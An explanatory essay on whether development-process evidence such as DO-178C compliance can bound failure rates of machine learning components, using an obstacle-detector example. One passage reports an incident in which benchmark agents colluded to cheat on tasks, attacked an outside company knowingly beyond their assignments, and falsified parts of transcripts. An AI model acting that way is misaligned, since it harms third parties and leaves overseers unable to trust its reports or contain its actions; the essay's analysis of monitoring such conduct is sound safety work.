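# Can process-based certification give reliability bounds for machine learning systems?

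## What a failure bound is and why machine learning makes one hard to give

A failure bound is a justified claim, made with a stated level of confidence, that a given kind of failure happens no more often than a stated rate. An example is the claim that a protection system will fail on no more than one demand in a thousand, provided there is evidence to support it. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers support such claims partly with evidence about how they built the software, along with testing, redundancy and simpler backup systems. Machine learning systems get their behaviour from training on examples, and nobody can list in advance all the ways they may fail, so it is unclear whether the aviation and nuclear methods can provide a bound for them.

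Suppose a neural network in an automated vehicle examines camera images and reports obstacles, and it misses 1% of the obstacles in test images. The safety requirement for the whole vehicle allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when an obstacle lies ahead and the vehicle has to stop. If the vehicle has no other way to detect obstacles, and the network does as well on the road as on the test images, the vehicle will fail about 100 times in 10,000 demands. The 1% figure seems fair compared with results on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, where an error rate of 5% counts as excellent according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), though sorting photographs and spotting obstacles are different tasks.

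### Terms

In dependability engineering, a failure occurs when a system departs from its specified or expected behaviour (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*). The vehicle that drives into a pallet has failed. A fault is a defect in a design or program that can cause a failure on some inputs, such as a speed calculation that overflows on a steep slope. A fault can exist for a very long time without causing a failure. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reproduces data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

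Two measures of how often a system fails are common in this field. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it has to act. It suits equipment that acts only occasionally, like the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, for which Littlewood gives a requirement of one failure in 1,000 demands. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour or per mile of operation. It suits equipment that works continuously, like aircraft flight control, which has a target of one failure in a billion hours. Converting between the measures requires knowing how often demands arrive. If the example vehicle meets two obstacles an hour, one failure in 10,000 demands equals one failure in 5,000 hours.

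Confidence is a separate number from either of these. It expresses how strongly the evidence justifies believing the bound. Bloomfield and Rushby treat it as a subjective probability, so an assessor who is 95% confident that the development work succeeded puts the chance that faults remain at 5%. The evidence can also limit which bound an assessor can claim, as it did at Sizewell B. The original requirement there was one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood reports that the experts agreed the evidence did not support that figure but did support one in 1,000, which proved sufficient once engineers had re-examined the safety case for the wider plant. The software may well have failed less often than that, but nobody could show that it did.

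A failure probability also has to be stated for particular operating conditions. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) takes the idea from conventional software engineering and argues that any reliability assessment should model it explicitly. For the vehicle, the profile might put 90% of obstacles in daylight and 10% at dusk. The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions under which a system is allowed to operate, such as dry private roads at under 20 km/h. The two can overlap in aviation work, where *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) proposes that the applicant list every operating condition and its expected proportion.

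A change in the profile alone can change the failure rate. Suppose the detector misses 0.5% of obstacles in daylight and 5.5% at dusk. If one obstacle in ten appears at dusk, it misses 1% overall. At a site where half the obstacles appear at dusk, the same network misses 3%. Littlewood says that the reliability of ordinary software, too, is always relative to a particular environment, and that engineers had no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

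Process evidence is evidence about how people specified, built, reviewed and checked a system, as distinct from observations of its behaviour. An example is a signed record that a second engineer reviewed every braking requirement. An assurance level is a grade in a standard that sets how much of this work a developer must do, based on how severe a failure would be. The National Academies give traffic lights as a possible example of the lowest of four levels and fly-by-wire flight control as an example of the highest.

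### Why a program that never changes has a failure probability

Littlewood argues that software failures can be given a probability because the inputs are uncertain. A program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault, but nobody knows when the environment will next present such an input, so nobody knows when the next failure will come.

In symbols, let F be the set of inputs on which the program fails, and let Q(x) be the probability, under the operational profile, that the next demand presents input x. Then

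probability of failure on demand = the sum of Q(x) over all x in F.

The program determines F and the environment determines Q. A program can contain many faults and still be very reliable if the inputs that trigger them rarely occur.

A trained network fits the same formula, so long as its parameters stay fixed after training: the same image then gives the same answer. (Some networks go on learning in service, so that F itself moves. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for the British nuclear regulator, sets these largely aside, because an assessor would have to show that every possible change of behaviour is safe.)

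A common explanation of why machine learning is hard to certify is that it is probabilistic. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, reports the safety engineer Philip Koopman's argument that this breaks the V-model, the standard picture of development in which engineers divide requirements step by step and then check each step on the way back up. The argument has some merit, but by Littlewood's reasoning it cannot be the whole explanation, since the failures of an ordinary program are also a matter of probability. The more important difference seems to be how much anyone can find out about F without running the system.

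### Written programs and trained models

Engineers build a conventional program by turning requirements into specifications and specifications into code, so a reviewer can check which requirement a piece of code serves and whether it does so correctly. Process evidence bears on F because careful checking of this kind can remove faults, or at least give grounds for thinking that few remain.

The developers of the obstacle detector instead collect images, label the obstacles in them, and choose the general shape of a network. A training algorithm then adjusts millions of numerical parameters, called weights, to reduce a loss function, which is a score of the network's errors on the labelled images. The developers check progress on a second set of images and measure the final error rate on a third set that played no part in training. No one writes down what an obstacle looks like. There may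 well be a requirement ("detect every obstacle taller than 20 cm"), but no one can trace it to particular weights. Adelard says that current AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour and are opaque in how they reach decisions, and that together these make it very difficult to work out what hazards the system could create.

A non-zero error rate also makes a failure bound hard to give. The National Academies note that training rarely drives the loss to zero, and that even zero loss on the training images would not guarantee zero loss on new ones. In the classical argument, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, engineers examine a system's design and construction to gain confidence that it contains few or no faults, and from that they infer that it will seldom fail. A detector that misses 1% of obstacles is already known to have faults, so the argument would need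 a different starting point, perhaps confidence that the misses are of known and harmless kinds. The opacity of the network makes that confidence hard to get.

The code can also be correct while the output is wrong. The software that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds. Engineers could check it to the highest grade in any standard, and the detector would still miss a grey pallet against a grey wall, because the miss comes from the weights. Data can cause failures in conventional systems too. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In Shaw's paraphrase of its first analysis, the company had validated the code months before and had only released data. In a trained network, the weights are data in this sense, and they determine nearly all of the interesting behaviour.

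Written software can also meet its specification and still fail. Shaw retells Nancy Leveson's case of a chemical reactor whose software was required to leave all "controlled variables" as they were if a fault occurred. The engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought the phrase meant values in the software, such as the setting of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the valve had opened, and the reactor overheated. An investigator could, however, find the ambiguous phrase, correct it, and look for others like it. The National Academies hold that a large network cannot be inspected this way, since it is difficult to tell even how the network defines the features it picks out.

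Even the measured 1% error rate is a probability of failure on demand only if the test images resemble a fair sample from the operational profile. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists as an open challenge how to get from probabilities measured on a dataset to probabilities in the real environment. According to the National Academies, one difficulty is that camera images contain so many pixels that every image is far from every other, so it is hard to say what it would mean for a dataset to "cover" the conditions of use.

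In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) acknowledge that existing safety standards were not written with AI in mind. They suggest that in many applications the simplest possible technology should work alongside the AI to stop unknown failures from causing harm. The news site MeriTalk highlighted the paper's statement that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system.

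### A bound in advance, or a rising percentage

One response to this difficulty is to insist on a justified bound before deployment and look for a way to compute it. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) takes this approach, with aviation as its explicit model. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical tool would then compute an upper bound on the system's failure rate from its outputs alone, and the system would pass or fail on that basis.

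Their claim that this is the instrument AI regulation lacks looks too strong for the obstacle detector. The tool makes small random changes to sample inputs and estimates how often a change produces a wrong answer. As they describe the procedure, it does this only for samples that the network already classifies correctly. The resulting figure measures how easily such changes turn a right answer into a wrong one, and leaves out the 1% of obstacles that the detector misses to begin with.

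The other response treats reliability as a percentage that rises with better models. An older detector missed 3%, this year's misses 1%, a later one may miss 0.3%, and on this view the remaining misses eventually stop mattering. This view is natural in a field that ranks systems by benchmark score, and it is sensible for many purposes. Shaw argues that software often need only be good enough for its purpose, because mistakes can cost less to handle than to prevent. She also says that the required confidence should rise as the consequences of failure grow and as people become less likely to notice a problem and step in. Both conditions call for high confidence in an automated vehicle, because its failures can be severe and people may not notice them in time to step in.

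Bloomfield and Rushby welcome work that makes AI systems more reliable, but they do not count it as assurance. In their view, assurance requires a limit on how often the system will fail and good reasons for believing that limit. The disagreement is partly about how a reliability figure will be used. Choosing between two detectors requires knowing which misses fewer obstacles, while deciding whether to let a vehicle operate near people requires a limit on how often it will fail and some idea of how far to trust that limit.

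### Where to place the trust

People who want a bound must also choose which part of the system it should depend on. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a trustworthiness perspective from a dependability perspective. Under the first, engineers seek assurance for the AI component itself through careful training, testing, analysis and internal restrictions. Under the second, they try to trust that component as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that check or override it, some of which they can build and assure conventionally. Safety engineers took much the same approach years ago to off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability perspective, but they describe a spectrum along which assessors differ in how much credit they give the AI component.

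In this example, an assessor who gives the detector no credit needs the rest of the vehicle alone to keep failures to one in 10,000. One who relies only on the detector needs its failure rate to be a hundred times lower, and needs evidence that it is. An assessor might instead accept a justified 1% failure rate for the detector. The other safeguards would then have to catch 99% of the obstacles it misses, since 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000. But those obstacles are likely to be the hard ones, and a safeguard that catches 99% of obstacles in general may do much worse on them.

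How far a system can go toward the dependability end depends on its task. If an unmanned aircraft only has to stay inside a set block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can check that it does. Checking is harder for a vehicle that must avoid obstacles, because whatever checks the detector must also perceive the obstacles, and may need machine learning to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that systems of this kind need both perspectives.

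## Stating which failures are to be bounded and how rare they must be

Engineers must decide which failures to count before they can bound how often those failures occur. They start by looking for hazards, which Bloomfield and Rushby define as circumstances with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. In one method, HAZOP, analysts ask what would happen if each output in a design were late, wrong or missing. If the obstacle detector reports a pallet late, the vehicle brakes too late. If it reports a pallet that isn't there, the vehicle stops suddenly, perhaps with another vehicle close behind. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI may need further prompts, such as asking what would happen if an output "is a lie" or "is offensive".

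Dealing with one hazard often creates another. A fire suppression system reduces the danger from fire, but it can itself fail, so engineers have to repeat the analysis. Similarly, making the detector more sensitive to obstacles will reduce the number of pallets it misses but cause more braking for shadows.

The hazards then have to be turned into a rule for counting failures. For the vehicle, a failure might be any contact with an obstacle taller than 20 cm that was in view early enough for braking to prevent it. This rule excludes hitting a box that falls from a shelf just in front of the vehicle, and someone has to decide whether that exclusion is acceptable.

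A safety analysis can easily omit a failure that needs to be bounded. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) re-examines an earlier safety analysis of an aircraft emergency braking system that uses a neural network to detect No Entry signs during taxiing. The earlier analysis treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. Pai points out that an alert can be missing while all the equipment is working, because the network has not detected the sign.

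The right unit for a failure rate depends on the kind of failure. Missed obstacles can be counted per demand, but false stops happen when there is no obstacle, so they need a rate per hour or per mile. Aviation mostly uses hourly rates, and *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the American aviation regulator (the FAA), explains how to calculate an average probability per flight hour. Such averages can be misleading. If a fault can cause a failure only at landing, an aircraft on four-hour flights has a quarter of the hourly failure rate of one on one-hour flights, though each landing is just as dangerous.

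### Where the targets come from

Aviation's best-known target comes from the lifetime of a fleet. Regulators require that no catastrophic failure, one that prevents continued safe flight and landing, be expected in the operating life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each. The larger figure gives 1.5 billion hours, so the failure rate has to be about one in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

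The International Federation of Airworthiness describes another way to derive the same number. The objective is less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and each gets an equal share, the limit for each is one in a billion hours. On this reasoning, the one-in-a-billion figure applies to a single failure condition, and the limit for the aircraft as a whole is 100 times higher.

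For cars, targets are usually based on the record of human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby give a fatal accident rate in the United States of a little over 10 per billion miles, and consider a target for self-driving cars of one death per billion miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, this is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which they round up to about 10⁻⁷. But they doubt that the public would accept this target. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, which now has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, would be a disaster. A target 100 to 1,000 times better than human drivers would be roughly 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about as strict as the aviation figure or stricter.

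The requirement for the Sizewell B protection system, one failure in 1,000 demands, is stricter than it looks beside these, because the system has to act only when something else has already gone wrong. If that happened once a year (an assumed figure), the system would fail to act about once in 1,000 years, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The example vehicle's target, one failure in 5,000 hours, is much looser and would make sense only if its collisions were slow and mostly harmless.

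Once there is a target for the whole system, engineers divide it among the parts. If a vehicle fails whenever its detection, computer or brakes fail, its chance of failure is at most the sum of the chances for those three parts. With a target of 10 failures in 100,000 demands, the engineers might allow one for the computer and one for the brakes, leaving eight for detection. Pai notes that aviation has so far allocated such numbers only to hardware, while conventional software gets an assurance level instead. Pai expects regulators to require both for learned components.

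A target per hour also has to become a target per input before anyone can compare it with a model's error rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the conversion. If a program has the same probability p of failing on each input, and receives K inputs per hour, then over t hours

probability of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is close to Ktp when p is very small.

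If a requirement allows one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and the program receives ten inputs a second, each mission contains 360,000 inputs. The probability of failure per input, p, can then be at most 10⁻⁹ divided by 360,000, or 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. This requirement equals 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour, which is ten times stricter than the usual aviation figure. The limit on p is looser for systems that receive inputs less often. With one input a minute and one failure allowed in a billion hours, p can be as high as 1.67 × 10⁻¹¹.

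### From a model's error rate to a system's failure rate

An error rate of 1% is far above the 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ in Butler and Finelli's calculation, but that calculation counts a single wrong output as a failure of the whole system. A vehicle with a camera need not fail whenever its detector misses an obstacle in one frame, because the same obstacle appears in many frames and the software that receives the detector's reports can make up for a missed detection.

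Pai works through this translation for the taxiing aircraft. The braking system is meant to warn the crew, who should be watching for the signs themselves, so the safety assessment rates its failure as minor and allows 10⁻³ failures per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure, limits the network to 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight. The assessment assumes two signs per flight, so it halves this limit to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

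The next step is from signs to images. Given the taxiing speed, the braking power, three seconds for the pilot to react and a sign 85 metres away, the network has time to examine 12 images. Software then confirms the sign if the network has found it in at least 6 of them. If each image has the same independent chance p of a miss, the chance of failing to confirm is the probability of seven or more misses in twelve:

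P(no confirmation) = the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. On paper, then, a network that misses one image in ten can serve in a system that misses at most 2 signs in 10,000.

That result depends heavily on the images being independent, and successive frames are not, because they show almost the same scene. A network that misses a grey pallet against a grey wall in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If the example detector misses 1% of images and the vehicle uses the same rule, the formula gives about 8 missed obstacles in a trillion, which is far below the required one in 10,000 but isn't credible. If the network misses the same obstacles in all twelve frames, the vehicle fails once in 100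 demands. Even if only one obstacle in 1,000 is undetectable at every distance, no rule for combining frames will bring failures below one in 1,000, which is ten times the limit.

Later processing can also make errors worse. If the software required a detection in all twelve frames before braking, the vehicle would fail to brake for about 11% of obstacles, even if misses were independent across frames. Butler and Finelli also mention that a design flaw can corrupt a program's internal state and so affect its later outputs. For example, a tracking program might delete an obstacle from its map after one missed frame.

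Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but argues that the formula only sets the requirements and that engineers must verify the finished system on real sequences, including their correlations. This seems right for the requirement on a whole taxi operation. It is less convincing for the limit of 0.1 per image, because a network could meet that limit comfortably and still miss the same few signs every time. A count of missed signs over many complete approaches would be more useful evidence. Pai also says that the requirements are too optimistic while they ignore false detections.

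Errors differ in their consequences too. If the detector misses 100 of 10,000 obstacles, its error rate is 1% whether it missed 99 plastic bags and one person or 99 people and one plastic bag. The National Academies describe an approach in which developers divide the operating conditions into scenarios and require lower error rates in the more dangerous ones. Ordinary training instead reduces the average error, and tends to trade more mistakes in rare situations for fewer in common ones.

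### Failures that nobody can list

All of this assumes that analysts can list the relevant failures in advance, as they must to draw a fault tree. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) describes the Common Criteria, a certification system that depends on the same assumption. It is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as routers and firewalls. A vendor's claim is in effect a list, for instance of twelve encryption options, and the evaluator tests each one. If only nine work, the claim is false.

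Patel, who has worked as an evaluator, argues that this method does not work for a machine learning component, because its behaviour is a learned function with no list to go through, and people discover its typical failures instead of specifying them beforehand. Patel also finds it unclear what a security requirement for a classifier should state. Patel argues from how the standard works and does not report any evaluation of a learned product. Still, the argument seems to apply to safety requirements, where "detect every obstacle" has the same problem.

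Part of the difficulty predates machine learning. Common Criteria evaluators also have to look for vulnerabilities, and as Patel says, no standard can prescribe the steps for finding an unknown flaw. One certified device for entering PINs could be attacked by pushing a paperclip through a small hole in its case. Nobody had considered this attack because it was so cheap. For conventional products, though, the list at least covers the intended functions.

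An incident in July 2026 shows how far a failure can be from any such list. OpenAI was running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether they can exploit flaws in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company. Many of the agents exchanging messages had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and were looking for a way to cheat. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

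The benchmark measures whether an agent exploits its target. An attack on another company counts as neither a success nor a failure, so even a very precise failure rate on the benchmark would not have covered it. Some people may have considered this possibility, but one of the investigators evidently did not expect it, and said so in a personal post, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

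To estimate how often a system fails, an assessor has to recognise failures when they happen, but does not have to list them in advance or know their causes. Butler and Finelli's model, for example, needs only a verdict of correct or incorrect on each output. The assessor can draw inputs from the operational profile and judge each result, without writing out the set F of inputs on which the program fails.

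This reply mostly works for collisions. The vehicle might hit a pallet, a deer or a machine that did not exist when the engineers trained the network, and a contact sensor could register all three. The National Academies point out that systems in open environments will keep encountering new kinds of object, even within their permitted operating conditions. Engineers therefore cannot list everything that might cause a collision, but they can still recognise one just as easily.

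The tests must still match the operational profile. Tests in spring, for example, would miss deer that cross the site only in autumn. The reply also helps only with measuring a failure rate by observation, which would take about a billion hours for a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Engineers who want to prevent collisions or build a guard against them still need to know a good deal about their causes.

The reply is much weaker for an assistant that will attempt any task a user gives it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a statistical test needs a correct test oracle, which decides whether the system passed each test. A sensor can do this for collisions. For legal advice the oracle might be a lawyer, but two lawyers may disagree, and the harm may appear only years later when a contract reaches court. It is also hard to count demands. An agent that works for a week and does one destructive thing has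 failed once, but out of an unclear number of demands.

One option is to bound a narrower event, such as an agent contacting a computer outside an approved list. A network monitor could detect this, and would probably have flagged the attack on Hugging Face even if nobody had imagined such an attack. The monitor's records would have to be stored where agents could not alter them, since Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A bound on forbidden connections would not cover bad legal advice, or harm that agents do through connections they are allowed to make. In the July incident, for example, the agents exchanged their messages through an internal service they had permission to use.

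## What compliance with a development standard shows about failure rates

Airliner software helps meet targets as strict as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but its developers do not have to give regulators a failure rate for it. Instead, they show that they followed DO-178C, a development standard that the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 as a light revision of DO-178B from 1992. Anyone hoping to certify a learned obstacle detector this way needs to know how much such evidence shows about failure rates, even for ordinary software.

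DO-178C has five assurance levels, each with a set number of objectives. An objective is something the developers must demonstrate, such as that the source code complies with the detailed requirements.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every statement, every decision, and each condition within a decision |
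| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount of code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No set amount of code |

Much of the work at Levels A to C is tracing. Developers break the system's requirements into software requirements, then into low-level ones detailed enough to code from, and they record which code carries out which requirement. A reviewer can then find functions that were left out, where a requirement has no code, and functions that were added, where code has no requirement. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) mention a flight simulator hidden in Excel 97, which users could open with an obscure series of keystrokes. In an avionics project, a reviewer tracing code back to requirements should find an addition like this.

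Reviewers also check each set of documents against the one above it. Where an objective requires independence, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

Engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise, which is called structural coverage. Suppose the vehicle's software brakes if it has detected an obstacle and the speed is above 5 km/h, or if someone has pressed an emergency button. At Level C, one test that makes the vehicle brake is enough to cover the braking statement. Level B also requires a test in which the vehicle does not brake. Level A requires tests showing that each of the three conditions can change the outcome on its own, and four of the eight possible combinations are enough to show this. If the tests leave some code unexercised, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

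### Levels and numbers

Developing software to Level A of DO-178C does not establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours, although both the level and that rate apply to catastrophic failures. The standard, as quoted by Daniels and Tudor, states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software", and that safety engineers may not use levels as they use hardware failure rates. It also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data such as defect counts, because its writers had no confidence in the methods available.

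Aviation guidance allows a hazardous failure about once in 10 million hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion, so the target for Level A software is a hundred times stricter than for Level B. Level A has two more objectives than Level B, and 12 more of its objectives must be met with independence. Nobody seems to have shown that this extra work makes software fail a hundred times less often, which is another reason to be cautious about inferring failure rates from compliance.

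A fault tree is hard to complete when the software is the only component without a failure figure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes the common workaround of giving the software an implausibly low figure, such as 10⁻³¹. In Ashmore's example, a program and a mechanical part back each other up, and a third component can by itself cause the system to fail. The mechanical part has a failure figure of 10⁻² and the third component 10⁻⁵. With 10⁻³¹ for the program, nearly all the risk comes from the third component, so engineers would try to improve that. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the pair contributes 10⁻⁴ even if its two members fail independently. The total risk is then 11 times higher, and most of it comes from the pair rather than the component the engineers chose to improve.

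IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, does pair its levels with numbers. It calls them safety integrity levels, or SILs.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

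These ranges are targets. Engineers work out how rarely a safety function may fail, look up the corresponding level, and apply the development techniques that the standard recommends for software at that level. No step measures whether software written with SIL 3 techniques fails less than once in 1,000 demands. An annex lists how much failure-free use would qualify existing software for each level, such as 46,000 demands for SIL 3 at 99% confidence, but that evidence comes from the record of use rather than the development techniques.

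In a 2021 report for the British nuclear regulator, ONR, Adelard found a lack of theories linking the results of a technique, such as an automated search of the code for errors, to a property of the whole system, such as its probability of failure on demand. The experts who wrote the standards had to rely on their experience of which techniques had been associated with good systems. Adelard also noted that the standards lack explicit validation, and that this makes it hard to write equivalent standards for machine learning.

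### The nuclear limit on claims

British nuclear inspectors use judgement to link the development process to a failure rate, and they limit how low a rate can be claimed. According to ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the lowest rate that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system is one failure in 10,000 demands, which is also the example vehicle's target for the whole system. The guide allows for a stricter claim if software engineering improves.

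Without a robust justification, inspectors should not accept a claim better than about three failures in ten demands. To claim a lower failure rate, the plant's operator needs two kinds of evidence. The first is "production excellence", meaning good practice from specification to final testing. The second is "independent confidence building", in which people independent of the supplier examine the finished product, preferably by different methods. The second kind is needed because uncertainty remains even after an adequate process, according to slides from the energy company EDF reproduced in *Assurance Cases* (Stroud, 2026). Engineers are not allowed to count the same use of a technique towards both.

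ONR also allows only modest reliability claims for following a process. For the most important systems, it expects SIL 4 techniques and accepts a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, the weak end of the SIL 4 range. SIL 2 techniques initially support a claim of one in 100 and SIL 1 techniques one in 10, which are also the weak ends of their ranges. With more evidence, an operator can claim the strong end for systems in these two lower groups, but the claim for the top group stays at one in 10,000.

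The experts at Sizewell B accepted a figure of one in 1,000, a weaker claim than even this ceiling allows. That figure did not have to rest on process alone. Ashmore notes that researchers in the 1990s used testing to produce quantified estimates of the protection software's reliability.

For complex control systems whose faults could start an accident, ONR takes the failure rate from experience. Two years of commissioning without a failure would support a claim of 0.5 failures a year. Because this figure is so cautious, the plant's designers have to rely mainly on other equipment.

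One of the regulator's rules fits a trained network badly. If the independent checks find a significant number of faults, ONR treats that as evidence against the whole production process. The operator must then correct the faults, re-examine the process for similar errors and repeat as many of the checks as needed. The rule suits software in which faults should be rare. But independent checkers would find about 100 misses in every 10,000 obstacles they showed to the example detector, however carefully its developers had worked. Applied literally, the rule would always treat the misses of such a detector as evidence against its production process.

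### From good process to rare failure

Process records contain no failure frequencies, so they can inform an estimate of a failure rate only through the classical argument that careful development leaves few or no faults. The argument is strongest when it concludes that no faults remain because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, a fault-free program never fails. An assessor who is 95% confident that no faults remain therefore believes there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is exactly zero. This would hold under any operational profile, which is a large advantage over test results. The assessor can then combine this belief with failure-free tests to get a bound on the failure rate.

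The inference is much weaker if the assessor believes only that few faults remain. One fault in code that runs every minute could cause a failure every day, while many of the IBM faults that Littlewood described would each take thousands of years to cause a failure. The assessor therefore also needs a reason to think that the remaining faults rarely cause failures. Testing provides some reason, because it tends to reveal the faults that cause failures often.

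Belief in fault-freeness is not available for the obstacle detector, whose misses are already known.

### Does stricter process produce fewer failures?

For conventional software, inferring a failure rate from compliance still depends on the process removing faults. A US National Research Council committee accepted in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) that better process can lead to better software, but judged the correlation too weak to count as evidence of dependability. It held that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

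The committee starts by contrasting software development with manufacturing. A factory makes thousands of identical parts, so inspectors can measure a sample and infer the quality of the rest. Software teams rarely make the same thing twice, so evidence about one program is of little use in judging the next.

Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, builds on the committee's study and also blames missing data. American road safety officials recorded about 40,000 fatal accidents a year and how different car models fared in crashes, which let researchers relate risk to design. Nobody collected similar data for software, although some companies could predict defect rates within their own product families. Jackson also singles out the Level A coverage requirement as extremely costly and says studies had not yet confirmed its benefits. Littlewood and Strigini had already written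 in 2000 that little was known about how much the various assurance techniques improved reliability.

The closest evidence to a direct comparison between avionics levels comes from the C-130J military transport aircraft. The British defence ministry had the aircraft's certified software re-examined using static analysis, which looks for errors in code without running it. Andy German and Gavin Mooney reported in 2001 that the analysts had found no clear difference in quality between Level A and Level B software. This is one aircraft with a limited set of suppliers, and an error in the code may never cause a failure, but the result still weakens the case for treating the levels as steps in reliability.

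The evidence supports only the conclusion that nobody can infer a failure rate from a software level, not that process makes no difference. No effect has been measured partly because Level A software fails so rarely that comparing failure rates between levels would take an enormous amount of flying.

### The service record in aviation

Defenders of DO-178C can cite the safety record since 1992. In 2022, when about 27,000 commercial jets were in service, Daniels and Tudor wrote that they knew of no accident in passenger service that had destroyed an aircraft because software developed to DO-178B had failed to implement its requirements. They conclude that nearly 30 years of experience show that the standard's objectives are sufficient.

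This is good evidence that the whole system of avionics development works. It is harder to use for a single new program, because the record combines many programs, and the aircraft carrying them had backup systems and crews who could recover from a software failure before it destroyed the aircraft. ONR warns of a similar problem with averages. If a control system performs 100 different actions and fails once a year, an assessor should not assume that each action fails once in 100 years, because one action may cause every failure. Similarly, a new program could fail much more often than the fleet's average.

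The condition about implementing requirements also excludes some well-known accidents. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw. Its software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust because the requirements allowed them only once both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. Another A320 overran the runway at São Paulo in 2007 after the pilot moved only one of the two thrust levers to reverse. The requirements did not let the software deploy reverse thrust at all in that case. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. Daniels and Tudor say the software was implementing its requirements correctly.

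Jackson thinks the Warsaw engineers might have caught their mistake if they had written the requirement in terms of the aircraft being on the ground, rather than the signals that usually indicate it. Someone might then have asked whether an aircraft could land on a wet runway without producing those signals. The National Research Council found that, in software generally, wrong or unstated assumptions about the environment cause far more failures than simple coding errors do, and often more serious ones.

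The A320 recall of late 2025 is harder to classify. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command from the pilots, injuring people on board. A month later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and that about 6,000 aircraft needed a fix, which for most meant returning to an earlier version of the software. By Airbus's account, the immediate cause was physical, but the newer software evidently protected the data less well than the older version. An investigator could call this a fault in the code or a missing requirement for protection.

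The record suggests that the DO-178C process is very good at making code match its requirements. It supports much less confidence that the requirements are right, and a bound on system failures requires confidence in both.

### What each activity means for a trained network

The activities in DO-178C were designed for programs that people write. Some would give an assessor useful information about the obstacle detector, and others almost none.

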